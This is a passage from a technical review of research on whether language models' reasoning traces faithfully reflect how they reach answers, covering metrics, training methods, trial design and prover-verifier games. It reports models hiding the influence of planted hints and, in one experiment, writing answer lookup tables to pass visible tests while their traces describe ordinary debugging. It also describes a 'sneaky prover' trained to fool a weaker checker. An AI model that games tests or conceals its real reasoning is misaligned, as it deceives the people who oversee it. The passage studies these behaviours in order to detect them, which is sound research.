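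If inserting a mistake does not change the answer, the model may have noticed the mistake and repaired it. Suppose an experimenter changes €41,200 to €14,200 in the invoice agent's trace. The agent still has the table, so it writes that the figure looks wrong, adds up the rows again and answers €41,200. The test would count the trace as unused, even though the agent used it and wrote out the correction. Experimenters can catch this by reading the rest of the trace, but a silent repair is harder to catch. *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) points out that deleting a fact from the trace doesn't delete it from the model's weights, so the model may restore it without writing anything.

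Edited traces are also unlike anything the model would normally write. If a trace stops mid-argument or includes a sentence from another model, the strangeness of the text may change the answer even if the missing or altered step didn't matter. Lanham and colleagues suspected something similar when rows of dots slightly reduced accuracy on some questions. One safeguard would be to make equally disruptive edits that leave the argument intact and measure how often they change the answer.

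### Removing and adding single steps

Basu and Chakraborty applied a finer version of these tests to 16 frontier models on up to six tasks. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time and recorded how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also gave the model each sentence on its own and recorded how often it recovered the original answer, which they call sufficiency. These concern single sentences, unlike the properties of whole traces that Jia and colleagues define. The combined score is

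necessity × (1 − sufficiency),

which is high when every sentence matters and none is enough alone. When judging whether film reviews were positive, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 88.3 per cent and a sufficiency of 1.6 per cent, so it scored 0.883 × 0.984 ≈ 0.87. GPT-5.4 scored almost zero, because removing a sentence changed its answer only 0.1 per cent of the time.

By also comparing accuracy with and without written steps, they sort models' behaviour on each task into three modes.

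| Mode | Gain in accuracy from writing steps | Necessity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine reasoning | over 20 points | over 20% | Nemotron-Ultra on school maths: 43 points, 89% |
| Scaffolding | over 20 points | 20% or less | Kimi-K2.5 on school maths: 94 points, 1% |
| Decoration | 20 points or less | 20% or less | DeepSeek-V3.2 on film reviews: −1 point, 11% |

Basu and Chakraborty use "scaffolding" to mean reasoning whose structure helps the model but whose content does not. A low necessity score doesn't show that a trace is scaffolding, because traces repeat themselves. Suppose a trace reads "3 × 6 = 18. Then 18 + 4 = 22." Deleting the first sentence leaves the 18 in the second, so the answer probably won't change, even if the model needed the multiplication to get the 18. Basu and Chakraborty would also have to remove every later use of the 18 to find out whether the multiplication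 mattered.

Some of the most striking figures may also reflect answers that the test failed to parse. A film review is either positive or negative, so a model that guessed would recover its original answer about half the time. When o4-mini saw a single sentence of its reasoning, it recovered its original answer 1.6 per cent of the time. Kimi-K2.5, asked to judge reviews without writing any steps, was right 3 per cent of the time. Basu and Chakraborty then tried three versions of the request, two with stricter format instructions, got 0 per cent each time, and concluded that Kimi cannot do the task without reasoning. But a model that cannot judge reviews should score near 50 per cent, so scores near zero suggest that the models often gave no usable answer. This would inflate o4-mini's measured necessity and Kimi's apparent gain from writing steps.

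The results for models whose answers hardly moved are more secure, though they partly reflect easy tasks. Removing a sentence changed Claude Opus's answer 3 per cent of the time when invented reviews contained a single cue, but 35 per cent of the time when they contained conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. Asking for better reasoning had less effect. When told to explain why each step was necessary, DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote 17.6 steps on average instead of 12.3, but necessity rose only from 14.1 to 15.4 per cent. Adding such an instruction to an agent's prompt might therefore lengthen its traces with little other benefit.

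Researchers can also add a step to the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserts thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" into the trace, then checks whether the model still gives the expected content and whether it discloses the reason for any change. DeepSeek-R1 gave the expected content 99.7 per cent of the time without an inserted thought, 43.6 per cent after a plausible one and 26.4 per cent after an extreme one. It disclosed the influence in only 35.3 per cent of cases with plausible thoughts and 5.1 per cent with extreme ones, so a user who saw only the output usually would not have learned why it changed. Since the model had not written the inserted thoughts itself, these results may overstate how often it would conceal its own reasons.

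### Changing the model's activations

Some experiments leave the text alone and intervene inside the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, run a model twice on each question. In the first run it answers directly, and in the second it answers after reading its own trace. A sparse autoencoder, which is a separate network that breaks activations down into many simpler features, identifies the features active at the point of answering. The researchers treat these features as concepts, and remove from the direct run every concept that is active in both. Their measure of faithfulness is the resulting fall in the probability of the answer:

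Δp = P(answer | original activations) − P(answer | activations without the shared concepts).

If the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.3, for example, Δp would be 0.6.

The experiment covered five open models, with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, and four sets of questions. Removing the shared concepts had a large effect, while removing the same number of other active concepts had almost none. The effect was usually strongest in the middle-to-late layers. Counting shared concepts would have been a poor substitute for removing them, because a high overlap raised the chance of a large effect by only 8 per cent over the baseline. Some of the concepts that mattered did not appear in the written trace.

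The experiment shows that the direct answer depends on concepts that are also active after the model reads its trace, but these concepts may not have come from the reasoning. Both runs contain the same question, and the researchers kept only cases in which both gave the same answer, so the shared concepts might represent the question's topic or the chosen option. Repeating the test with an irrelevant trace that ends in the same answer would help show whether the concepts came from the reasoning. If Δp stayed just as high, it would not be measuring whether the reasoning was faithful.

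### Making the model unlearn a step

A model can restore what an experimenter deletes from its trace, so Tutek and colleagues alter the model's weights instead. They split a trace into sentences and, for each sentence, train a copy of the model to make that sentence's content less probable. They then ask the copy to answer without a trace. If unlearning at least one sentence changes the answer, they count the trace as faithful.

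This result would prove little if the training had damaged the model generally, so the researchers tested each copy on 20 other questions from the same set. On average, at least 94.8 per cent of those answers stayed the same, and scores on a broad test of knowledge hardly changed. The erasure was partial, reducing the probability of the target sentence by 19 to 72 per cent on average, depending on the model and the questions.

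Tutek and colleagues tested four models, with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters, on up to 250 questions from each of four sets. Unlearning changed the answer for between 22 and 71 per cent of traces. It changed more answers than a version of the mistake-insertion test in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. With Llama 3 8B on harder school science questions, unlearning changed the answer for 40 per cent of traces, while inserting mistakes changed it for 16 per cent. They conclude that editing the text may underestimate how faithful traces are.

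The researchers regard their figures as a lower bound. If the answer survives erasing the reasoning, the trace may be unfaithful, but the erasure may also have failed, or the model may have had another way to reach the answer. The lowest figure, 22 per cent, came from the combination with the weakest erasure.

However, a changed answer may be less conclusive than they suggest. Traces often include a sentence that states the answer outright, and training a model against "so the answer is B" could turn it away from B without revealing anything about the reasoning. Such sentences would be better left out of the score. The researchers also used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a trace, so the test can show that an answer depends on knowledge stated in the trace, but not that the model needed to write that knowledge down. The test would be hard to apply to the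 invoice agent's sum, because the rows are in the prompt, not the weights, and Tutek and colleagues note that arithmetic is harder to unlearn than facts.

In a further study using 100 examples, people rated how well individual steps supported the model's answer. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with how far the answer's probability fell when the model unlearned the step. If the method does identify the steps that matter, a reviewer who looks for the cause of a failure in the most convincing steps will often be looking at the wrong ones.

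## Whether faithfulness scores can show that one design is better

Developers would like to use scores from these experiments to choose between designs. Basu and Chakraborty, for example, conclude that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, is the strongest predictor of faithful reasoning in their sample. Their evidence is mostly single-sentence scores for models from several companies, and those models differ in many ways besides reinforcement learning. OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models fit the conclusion, but Basu and Chakraborty acknowledge that Grok and Gemini contradict it.

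To claim that design A reasons more faithfully than design B, a developer needs a score that ranks systems correctly when the right ranking is already clear. The developer also has to rule out other explanations for the difference in scores, such as one design producing longer traces, and test both designs on the same set of questions, which must be large enough.

### Whether the scores agree

Two scores that measured the same property would usually agree on the same text. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applies two faithfulness measures to explanations that four models gave for their answers to common-sense questions. On average, the measures disagreed on 48 per cent of the items, close to the 50 per cent expected from two coin tosses. One measure was also more lenient, passing 104 explanations per model that the other failed and failing only 46 that the other passed.

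Even if scores disagree on existing text, training a model to improve one score might also improve the others. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method called FaithMATE. A model writes several traces for each question and is then trained either to imitate the highest-scoring trace or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. The experiments used three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on elementary science and one on logic.

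Four of their six scores come from editing the trace by cutting it short, inserting a mistake, replacing it with dots or paraphrasing part of it. The fifth compares the words in the question that influenced the trace with those that influenced the answer. The sixth is Tutek and colleagues' unlearning test.

Training on the unlearning score improved the other scores most reliably. It raised them in 24 of 30 combinations of model, training method and score on the science questions, and in 23 of 25 on the logic questions. Training on an editing score raised the unlearning score in 40 of 48 combinations. Training on one of the four editing scores raised another less often, in 45 of 72 combinations on science and 51 of 72 on logic. If the scores had moved up or down at random, about 36 of 72 would have risen. The combinations share models and questions, so they are weaker evidence than the same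 number of separate experiments.

Llama 3.1 8B's results on the science questions show how uneven the transfer was. Higher is better in the first three columns, and the paraphrasing score should be close to zero.

| Score used in training | Cutting short | Inserting a mistake | Replacing with dots | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Cutting short | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
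| Inserting a mistake | 0.119 | 0.191 | 0.163 | −0.038 |
| Replacing with dots | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.150 | 0.097 | 0.175 | −0.012 |

Training on mistakes almost doubled the mistake score but slightly lowered the cutting score and worsened the paraphrasing score. Across all models and questions, it worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that the mistake and paraphrasing scores conflict because a model does better on the first by reacting to changes in the trace and better on the second by ignoring them. A developer who reported only one of these two scores could therefore have described either a large improvement in faithfulness or a decline, depending on which one they chose.

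When several scores rose together, it was mostly because the traces fitted the answer better. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B chose a spa trip as a good way to improve health, but wrote in its trace that spa trips might not do much for general health. After training, it wrote that rest is good for health. The new trace is more coherent, but a model that had picked the answer first and justified it afterwards could have written the same thing.

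### Scores against a known answer

Sun and colleagues point out that there is no gold standard for checking faithfulness scores, and they did not try to establish which scores are valid. Some researchers build a substitute, either by comparing models they think they can already rank or by planting the reason for a model's answer.

Jia and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B only on difficult science questions where a hint changed the model's answer. According to ratings by four LLM judges, Qwen's traces acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's in 54.3 per cent. The researchers therefore treated Qwen as the more faithful model and checked whether their own scores, calculated without looking for hints, would also rank it higher.

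The entropy score did so, as did two gradient scores, which compare how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the trace and in the prompt. The trace-masking score ranked the two models in the wrong order, because hiding the trace changed Qwen's answers less than DeepSeek's. This may be because the hint had already swayed the model on all of these questions. A model that openly follows a hint may give the same answer from the hint alone, so hiding the trace has little effect even though the trace was candid.

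This test is better at showing that a score is bad than that it is good, because it compares only two models, and a score that ranked them at random would be right half the time. The ordering also depends on the LLM judges and on the assumption that mentioning a hint is what makes a trace faithful.

Faithfulness metrics can be tested more reliably when the reason for a model's answer has been planted. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) did this in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* by changing which facts a model relies on. In most experiments, they put the false fact in the model's context. For example, one version of the model treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons. The researchers gave the Berlin version an explanation citing Berlin and one citing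 London, then checked whether each metric scored the Berlin explanation higher. A metric's diagnosticity is the fraction of such pairs that it gets right, so guessing should give 0.5.

They tested seven metrics on four tasks with two models, and no metric scored above 0.5 in all eight tests. Paraphrasing did best, clearly beating guessing in five of them. No metric clearly beat guessing on questions that required several facts. On simple fact-checking, replacing the explanation with dots scored 0.82 for a Qwen model but 0.28 for a Gemma model, which means this metric usually rated the true reason higher for Qwen but the false reason higher for Gemma. Someone who used it to compare designs built on those two models could easily get the ranking backwards.

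Some of the other low scores are weaker evidence against the metrics. Two metrics that return only pass or fail scored close to zero, but they often tie, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The edits also seem to have failed in the analogy task, where the models found the supposedly faithful explanation more natural less than half the time. The fact-checking edits nearly always worked, so those results deserve more weight.

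Small models trained on artificial problems allow an even cleaner test. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes stepwise reasoning, in which the answer depends only on the written intermediate step, from skip-step reasoning, in which it depends only on the question. Given 3 × 6 + 4, both kinds of model would write 18 + 4 and answer 22. If an experimenter changes the middle step to 20 + 4, the stepwise model answers 24, but the skip-step model still answers 22. A faithfulness score that could not tell these models apart would be little help in choosing between designs, though a score that could might still fail on ordinary prose.

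*FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) instead labels traces one at a time and measures how well common metrics agree with those labels, using kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 100 for perfect agreement. On logic questions, the metric that inserts mistakes into the trace scored between 6 and 30 across four models, and the one that cuts the trace short scored between −15 and 13. Random guessing scored −15 for one model, so chance alone can produce values of that size. The labels are also imperfect, and Sun and colleagues doubt that people can judge whether a trace matches a computation they cannot see.

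### Training a model to rely on its trace

Jia and colleagues then used their account of faithfulness to change how models learn. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem, and training adjusts its weights to make rewarded responses more likely. They kept the responses and rewards the same and changed only how the weights are adjusted. Their most successful method, CoT Gradient, lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the change in the weights. Three other methods block or disturb the path from the prompt to the answer during the adjustment.

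In one experiment, a small model was trained on arithmetic problems accompanied by a remark that a Stanford professor had guessed a certain answer. The guess was right three times in four. Under ordinary training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often but seldom mentioned them. With all four methods, traces contained the guessed value much more often. This measure can overstate disclosure, because a trace that worked out the right answer would contain a correct guess anyway. A better test changed the guess in either the prompt or the trace. Ordinary training made the answer depend increasingly on the guess in the prompt, while CoT Gradient and two of the other methods avoided this.

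Another experiment rewarded models for repairing programs so that they passed a set of visible tests. The models learned to write lookup tables containing the expected answers, which passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32 per cent of the hidden ones. After ordinary training, the traces described routine debugging and almost never revealed the table. After training with CoT Gradient, the traces usually included the table. The models still cheated, but a reviewer could have caught them by reading the traces.

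In these experiments, the training and test problems contained the same kind of shortcut. For a harder test, the researchers trained a larger model on mathematics without hints and then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. The versions trained with CoT Gradient and with ordinary training had similar accuracy on problems without hints and followed the wrong hints about equally often. But the model became less likely to explicitly acknowledge the hints it followed under ordinary training, while its rate of acknowledgement stayed stable under CoT Gradient.

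This is better evidence about a design than a comparison of models from different companies, because the two versions started from the same model and used the same data and rewards. The disclosure results matter more than the improvement in gradient scores, because a method that changes how gradients reach the trace might improve those scores without making the trace disclose more.

### Other reasons for a higher score

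A difference in accuracy can look like a difference in faithfulness, particularly if researchers score only the questions that each model gets right. Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, measured this effect with arithmetic problems. They changed one intermediate value in each problem, had a program compute the new answer, and counted the model as compliant if it gave that answer. ZhipuAI's GLM-5.3 got 51.5 per cent of the original problems right. It complied on 50.7 per cent of all 1,000 problems, but on 58.1 per cent of those it had originally got right.

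If A is 1 when the model complies and 0 otherwise, and C is 1 when its original answer is correct and 0 otherwise, then scoring only correct answers changes the result by

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1).

Here the covariance, which measures how much the two outcomes tend to occur together, is 0.515 × 0.581 − 0.515 × 0.507 ≈ 0.038. Dividing by 0.515 gives 0.074, or 7.4 points. Scoring only correct answers would not change the result for a model that got everything right, because no answers would be removed. GLM-5.3 could therefore appear 7 points more faithful than a perfectly accurate model with the same true rate of compliance.

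The gap was positive for all four imperfect models that Pan and Pan tested, but for two of them it could have been chance. Their compliance measure is also close to a measure of skill, since the model only had to solve the altered problem. The experiment is therefore more convincing about the filter than about faithfulness. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) raises a different worry, that metrics fail to detect unfaithful traces where the model is wrong. If so, including the wrong answers is necessary but may not be enough.

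Difficulty can distort a comparison even if both designs are equally accurate overall. GLM-5.3 complied more often on problems with fewer operations, so testing one design on short problems and another on long ones would favour the first. Adjusting for difficulty may not fully correct this. When Pan and Pan reweighted the correct answers by the number of operations, they removed only 23 to 34 per cent of the gap.

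A longer trace can score higher without being more faithful. The unlearning test, for example, passes a trace if erasing at least one of its sentences changes the answer. Suppose each sentence has an independent 10 per cent chance of changing the answer when erased. A trace of four sentences then passes with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34 per cent, and one of twelve sentences with probability 1 − 0.9¹², or 72 per cent. Sun and colleagues also use the fraction of sentences whose erasure changes the answer, which avoids this problem but lowers the score of a trace that contains harmless padding.

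The gradient scores of Jia and colleagues have a similar weakness, because they add up sensitivity over every token. If each token counted equally, a 300-token trace after a 100-token prompt would receive 75 per cent of the total, and a 900-token trace would receive 90 per cent. Developers should therefore compare traces of similar length, or pad one design's traces with irrelevant text to see how much the score changes.

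Length is a particular concern when the design is meant to shorten traces. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares models with variants trained to reason more efficiently, using a score that does not count sentences. Other models read a trace and try to predict what the model that wrote it would decide in a similar case, such as that of a patient who differs only in having a higher genetic risk of diabetes. The score measures how much the trace improves these predictions, so it depends on which models make them. The researchers avoided stronger predictors because these would already do well without the trace, leaving less room for improvement.

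The results of hint tests also depend on how a reader judges whether a trace acknowledges the hint. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) examined 10,276 traces in which a hint had changed the answer of one of 12 open models. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested", referred the remaining traces to a panel of three LLM judges, and counted 82.6 per cent of all the traces as faithful. Another used a single judge, Claude Sonnet 4, to look for signs that the hint was a reason for the answer, and counted 69.7 per cent.

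The two methods also ranked the models differently. Qwen3.5-27B scored 98.9 per cent and OLMo-3.1-32B 71.9 under the first method, but 68.3 and 81.0 under the second. The methods disagreed most on hints that appealed to the user's or an expert's opinion, where the first method counted 97.3 per cent of traces as faithful and Claude 53.9. The first method accepted 883 of these traces that Claude rejected, while Claude accepted only two that the first method rejected. In such a trace, the model might mention that the professor suggested B, go through some chemistry and settle on B without admitting that it relied on the hint. Young also gives 74.4 per cent for the phrase search alone, but the paper's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82, so the 74.4 figure is best left aside.

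*Lie to Me* reports faithfulness scores of 39.7 to 89.9 per cent for 12 open models, the same range that Claude's verdicts give here. The other method gives a range of 37.1 to 98.9 per cent. Developers comparing designs should at least use the same judge for both, hide which design produced each trace, and check whether a stricter judge reverses the result.

A score also becomes less trustworthy once models are trained on it. *Position* (2026) treats many faithfulness tests as tests of self-consistency and proposes training models on them. This might produce better traces, but the score used for training could no longer provide independent evidence of that. Sun and colleagues combined the changes that training had made to two Llama models, one trained on cutting the trace short and the other on replacing it with dots. The cutting score rose from 0.121 to 0.376, and the paraphrasing score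 moved further from zero. A developer who trains on one score should judge the result by others, preferably by a test with a planted influence not used in training.

### How many questions a trial needs

Suppose the invoice company wants to know whether its new harness makes the agent more likely to disclose a misleading note. It plants notes with false totals and examines the eligible items, which are the traces in which a note changed the answer. It hopes to distinguish a disclosure rate of 60 per cent from one of 70 per cent.

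By convention, a trial should have at most a 5 per cent chance of finding a difference when none exists, and an 80 per cent chance of finding the expected difference if it is real. These choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 on the normal curve. The number of eligible items each design needs is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 − 0.6)² ≈ 353.

If a note changes the answer only 30 per cent of the time, the company has to run about 1,180 items per design (353 / 0.3) to get 353 eligible ones. To tell 60 per cent from 65, it would need about 1,466 eligible items per design, which means almost 4,900 runs.

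An imperfect judge raises the number of items needed. If the judge recognises 85 per cent of real disclosures and wrongly credits 10 per cent of silent traces, true rates of 60 and 70 per cent will appear as 55 and 62.5. The trial would then need about 672 eligible items per design. The formula also assumes that the items are independent. Young's 10,276 traces come from only 498 questions, each used with five types of hint and 12 models, so they contain less information than 10,276 independent cases would.

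### When two designs have different eligible items

An item becomes eligible only if the agent changes its answer, so the eligible items can't be listed in advance and depend partly on the design. Each model in Young's study faced 2,490 combinations of question and hint. Hints changed 554 answers from MiniMax-M2.5 and 1,308 from Qwen3.5-27B, so at least 754 of Qwen's eligible items were not eligible for MiniMax. Claude judged that MiniMax disclosed 73.1 per cent of its hints and Qwen 68.3 per cent, but these rates cover different sets of items.

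This can make a better design look worse. Suppose the company plants 1,000 notes. Under the old harness, 200 glaring errors and 200 subtle ones mislead the agent, which discloses 80 per cent of the glaring ones and 40 per cent of the subtle ones. Its disclosure rate is (160 + 80) / 400, or 60 per cent. The new harness catches 150 of the glaring errors before they mislead the agent, and the agent treats the rest as before. It now discloses 40 glaring errors and 80 subtle ones out of 250, or 48 per cent. The rate has fallen by 12 points, although the agent is just as likely as before to disclose any error that still misleads it.

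Running more notes would only make the company more confident in the wrong conclusion. It could instead compare the two harnesses on the 250 notes that mislead the agent under both. Both harnesses score 48 per cent on those notes, so the apparent decline disappears. This comparison leaves out the 150 notes that the new harness caught, and chance changes in the agent's answers would make it uncertain which notes belong in the common set.

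A common set can also require testing many notes. If each design independently follows 30 per cent of notes, only 9 per cent will mislead both, and finding 353 of them would take about 3,900 notes. Designs that use the same model will probably be misled by more of the same notes. Testing both designs on identical items also tends to reduce the number of items required, because differences between the items affect both designs.

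To draw a conclusion about all 400 notes that misled the old agent, the company can calculate bounds on the new agent's disclosure rate. The new agent disclosed 120 of them, and nobody knows what it would have done with the 150 that no longer mislead it. Its rate would be 30 per cent (120/400) if it disclosed none of those 150, and 67.5 per cent (270/400) if it disclosed them all. The old agent's 60 per cent lies between these bounds, so the company cannot tell from the data which agent is more candid. If only ten outcomes were unknown, the range would be 2.5 points wide, which might be narrow enough to tell.

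The company could also count how often a note misleads the agent without the agent disclosing it, as a share of all 1,000 notes. That rate falls from 16 per cent to 13 per cent. It combines resistance to bad notes with candour about them, so it does not measure faithfulness. But it does not depend on which items are eligible, and it may be closer to what the company cares about. By Claude's verdicts, the corresponding rates in Young's data are about 6 per cent for MiniMax and 17 per cent for Qwen, a much larger difference than their disclosure rates suggest.

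Similar problems arise wherever researchers choose items by how the model responds. Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found analyses restricted to correct answers, to answers that a hint had changed, and to questions that the model answered the same way with and without a trace. Tutek and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both use the last restriction. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace whenever the test has a definite right response for every item. This is possible for their arithmetic problems but not for a disclosure test, because a model that ignored a hint has no influence to disclose.

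### What several agreeing scores would establish

Suppose both designs are tested on the same items, with traces of similar length and more than one judge. If the new harness does better on hint disclosure, mistake insertion and unlearning, that would be good evidence that its traces are more closely connected to its answers on tasks like those in the trial. No single confound would easily explain all three results, because a lenient judge cannot affect unlearning and partial erasure cannot affect disclosure. Agreement between cutting the trace short and replacing it with dots would add less evidence, because both tests remove the trace and could fail for the same reason.

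Even broad agreement among the scores would not show how much more faithful the new design is, because a rise of 0.05 on one score has no equivalent on another. It also would not show that the traces disclose influences that nobody planted. A design that encouraged the model to build derivations backwards from a hinted answer, as in the trigonometry case, could do well on every test that edits the trace. It could also pass a hint test by mentioning the hint in the first line of the trace, while the rest still gave readers a false account of how the model reached its answer.

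## Experiments with checkable reasoning and trained self-reports

A failure can be legible even if the trace is unfaithful. A reviewer can catch a wrong answer without knowing how the model reached it if the model shows work that others can check or admits where it fell short. Researchers have trained models to write for a weaker checker, translated traces into a form that software can test, and trained models to report their own faults.

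### Training a model to convince a weaker checker

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, adapted a game that Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A large model, the prover, writes solutions to school maths problems. A much smaller one, the verifier, scores each solution by how likely it is to be correct. The prover has two roles. In its helpful role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its sneaky role it earns reward for wrong solutions that do so. Each round of training has three steps:

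1. Collect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, half of them correct, and train a fresh verifier to score the correct ones higher.
2. Train a fresh prover against this verifier on a separate set of problems, assigning the two roles equally often.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the material for the next verifier, so that a trick that worked in this round is less likely to work again.

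The prover writes a batch of solutions for each problem. If V′ is a solution's score minus the average score of the batch, the reward is

- V′, if V′ is positive and the solution suits the role
- −V′, if V′ is positive and the solution does not suit the role
- −1, if V′ is zero or negative.

Suppose the helpful prover writes two correct solutions, with V′ of 2.5 and −1, and two wrong ones, with V′ of 0.5 and −2. The correct solutions earn 2.5 and −1, and the wrong ones earn −0.5 and −1. The unconvincing correct solution therefore earns less than the mildly convincing wrong one. This departs from the theory behind the game, in which any correct solution should earn more than any wrong one, but Kirchner and colleagues found that this reward scheme worked better in practice.

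OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also tested whether people benefited, by giving contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When a prover was rewarded only for correct answers, its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors judging these as they did judging the original model's solutions. After several rounds of the game, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as the original model's, so the game preserved clarity but did not increase it.

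Training the helpful prover this way also raised accuracy only half as much as rewarding correct answers alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

The game worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing budget. With a ten-thousandth of that budget, training became unstable. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to check, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues caution that other training settings might have fixed both problems.

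The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over successive rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover wrote that 5 × 9 = 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by 5 instead of 3, giving 15, then multiplied by 5 again and answered 75. A calculator would expose the round 1 error but not the round 3 error, because every equation in the round 3 solution is true. Contractors also seemed to find later sneaky solutions harder to judge, though this comes from a pilot study with design flaws.

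Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the work between two models. They trained a solver only to get answers right, then trained a translator to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier could check them, while keeping the solver's answers. The translator also had a "sneaky" role, in which it argued for wrong answers. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 per cent of the time and the translator 56.9 per cent, compared with 22.3 per cent for a single prover trained in roughly the older way.

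That gap is much larger than the original experiment's, which Kim and Lee put at 60 per cent against 80. They suggest that their single prover may have done worse because it had no room to reason before writing its proof, so the comparison probably overstates the translator's advantage. They did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it gives the same answer as the solver, which is a much weaker requirement than showing how the solver reached it. A translator could replace the solver's muddled method with a tidy one that gives the same answer, and this could hide why the solver kept making a particular mistake.

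*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that prover–verifier games have mainly served as a training method. A user of the finished model gets clearer solutions but no check on any particular one. An exception is Self-Proving Models, a design in which a fixed verifier queries the model about each answer when someone uses it. The games also need training problems with known answers, which most real work, such as reconciling a company's invoices, does not provide.

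### Testing a trace with software

In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) examined how far software can check a reasoning trace without knowing the right answer. The study used LLaMA-2-7B-chat, which is weak by current standards and solved 27.8 per cent of 1,319 school maths questions.

In one question, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each, so she makes $18. The model's trace contained four equations:

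16 × 3 = 48
48 − 3 = 45
45 − 4 = 41
2 × 41 = 82

The software extracts the equations and tests each one with an algebra program. All the equations in this trace are true. The software also checks whether the trace uses the numbers in the question, whether every other number comes from an earlier step, and whether the trace computes the kind of quantity the question asks for. A classifier combines these signals with the wording of the trace. It gave this trace a score of 0.581, below the 0.683 needed to flag it as wrong.

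Next, the software turns the trace into a small program by replacing its numbers with the quantities they match in the question:

answer = price × (eggs × eaten − eaten − baked)

The software then changes one quantity and compares the program's result with the model's answer to the altered question. If the price rises to $5, the program gives 205, but the model answers 450. If the ducks lay 32 eggs, the program gives 178, but the model answers 72. The software counts each mismatch as evidence against the trace.

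The software's verdict was right partly by luck. The true answers to the altered questions are 45 and 50, so the model got both wrong. If it had consistently multiplied the eggs laid by the eggs eaten, its answers would have matched the program's and the software would have supported the trace.

Over the whole test set, 67.1 per cent of wrong traces contained no false equation. The classifier that checks a trace for internal consistency was least useful on these traces, where the arithmetic was sound but the plan was wrong. It flagged only 12 per cent of them, compared with 18.3 per cent of correct traces.

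Altering the question caught more of these errors but also produced many false alarms. Hegde could apply this test to 847 traces, and it refuted 83.6 per cent of the wrong ones and 45.5 per cent of the correct ones. Support was more informative than refutation, since 60.6 per cent of supported traces were correct, compared with 31.6 per cent of all 847.

Hegde sorted the failures into eight types and trained another classifier to identify a failure's type from its trace. The table gives each type's share of the 1,068 failures in the training data, how often the classifier identified it correctly, and how often the altered question refuted traces of that type in the test data.

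| What went wrong | Share of failures | Type named correctly | Trace refuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong plan, sound arithmetic | 23.8% | 69.2% | 78% |
| Misread question | 23.7% | 38.2% | 85% |
| Computation error in a good plan | 12.7% | 42.5% | 83% |
| Needed value never computed | 10.7% | 62.8% | 84% |
| Symbols set up but not solved | 8.8% | 87.1% | 96% |
| No type clearly fits | 8.2% | 51.7% | 94% |
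| No engagement with the question | 6.8% | 95.3% | not tested |
| Text cut off | 5.2% | 98.9% | 92% |

The low figures for misread questions and computation errors measure how well the software identified the type of failure. It often detected that these traces were wrong but frequently misclassified the failure, which matters because Hegde used the diagnosis to guide a second attempt.

Those second attempts achieved little. The first classifier flagged 540 answers, of which 473 were wrong and 67 were right. Retrying them repaired 58 wrong answers and spoiled 50 right ones, a net gain of eight. If R is the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry repairs and D the share of flagged right answers that it spoils, retrying pays only if the proportion of flagged answers that are wrong exceeds

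D / (R + D) = 0.746 / (0.123 + 0.746) ≈ 86 per cent.

The classifier's proportion was 87.6 per cent, which was barely enough. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector would have gained only about 66 correct answers from the same number of retries, because this model rarely solved a question it had just failed. A stronger model might correct more of its failed answers, and a company could send flagged answers to a person instead of retrying them.

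### Errors in the translation

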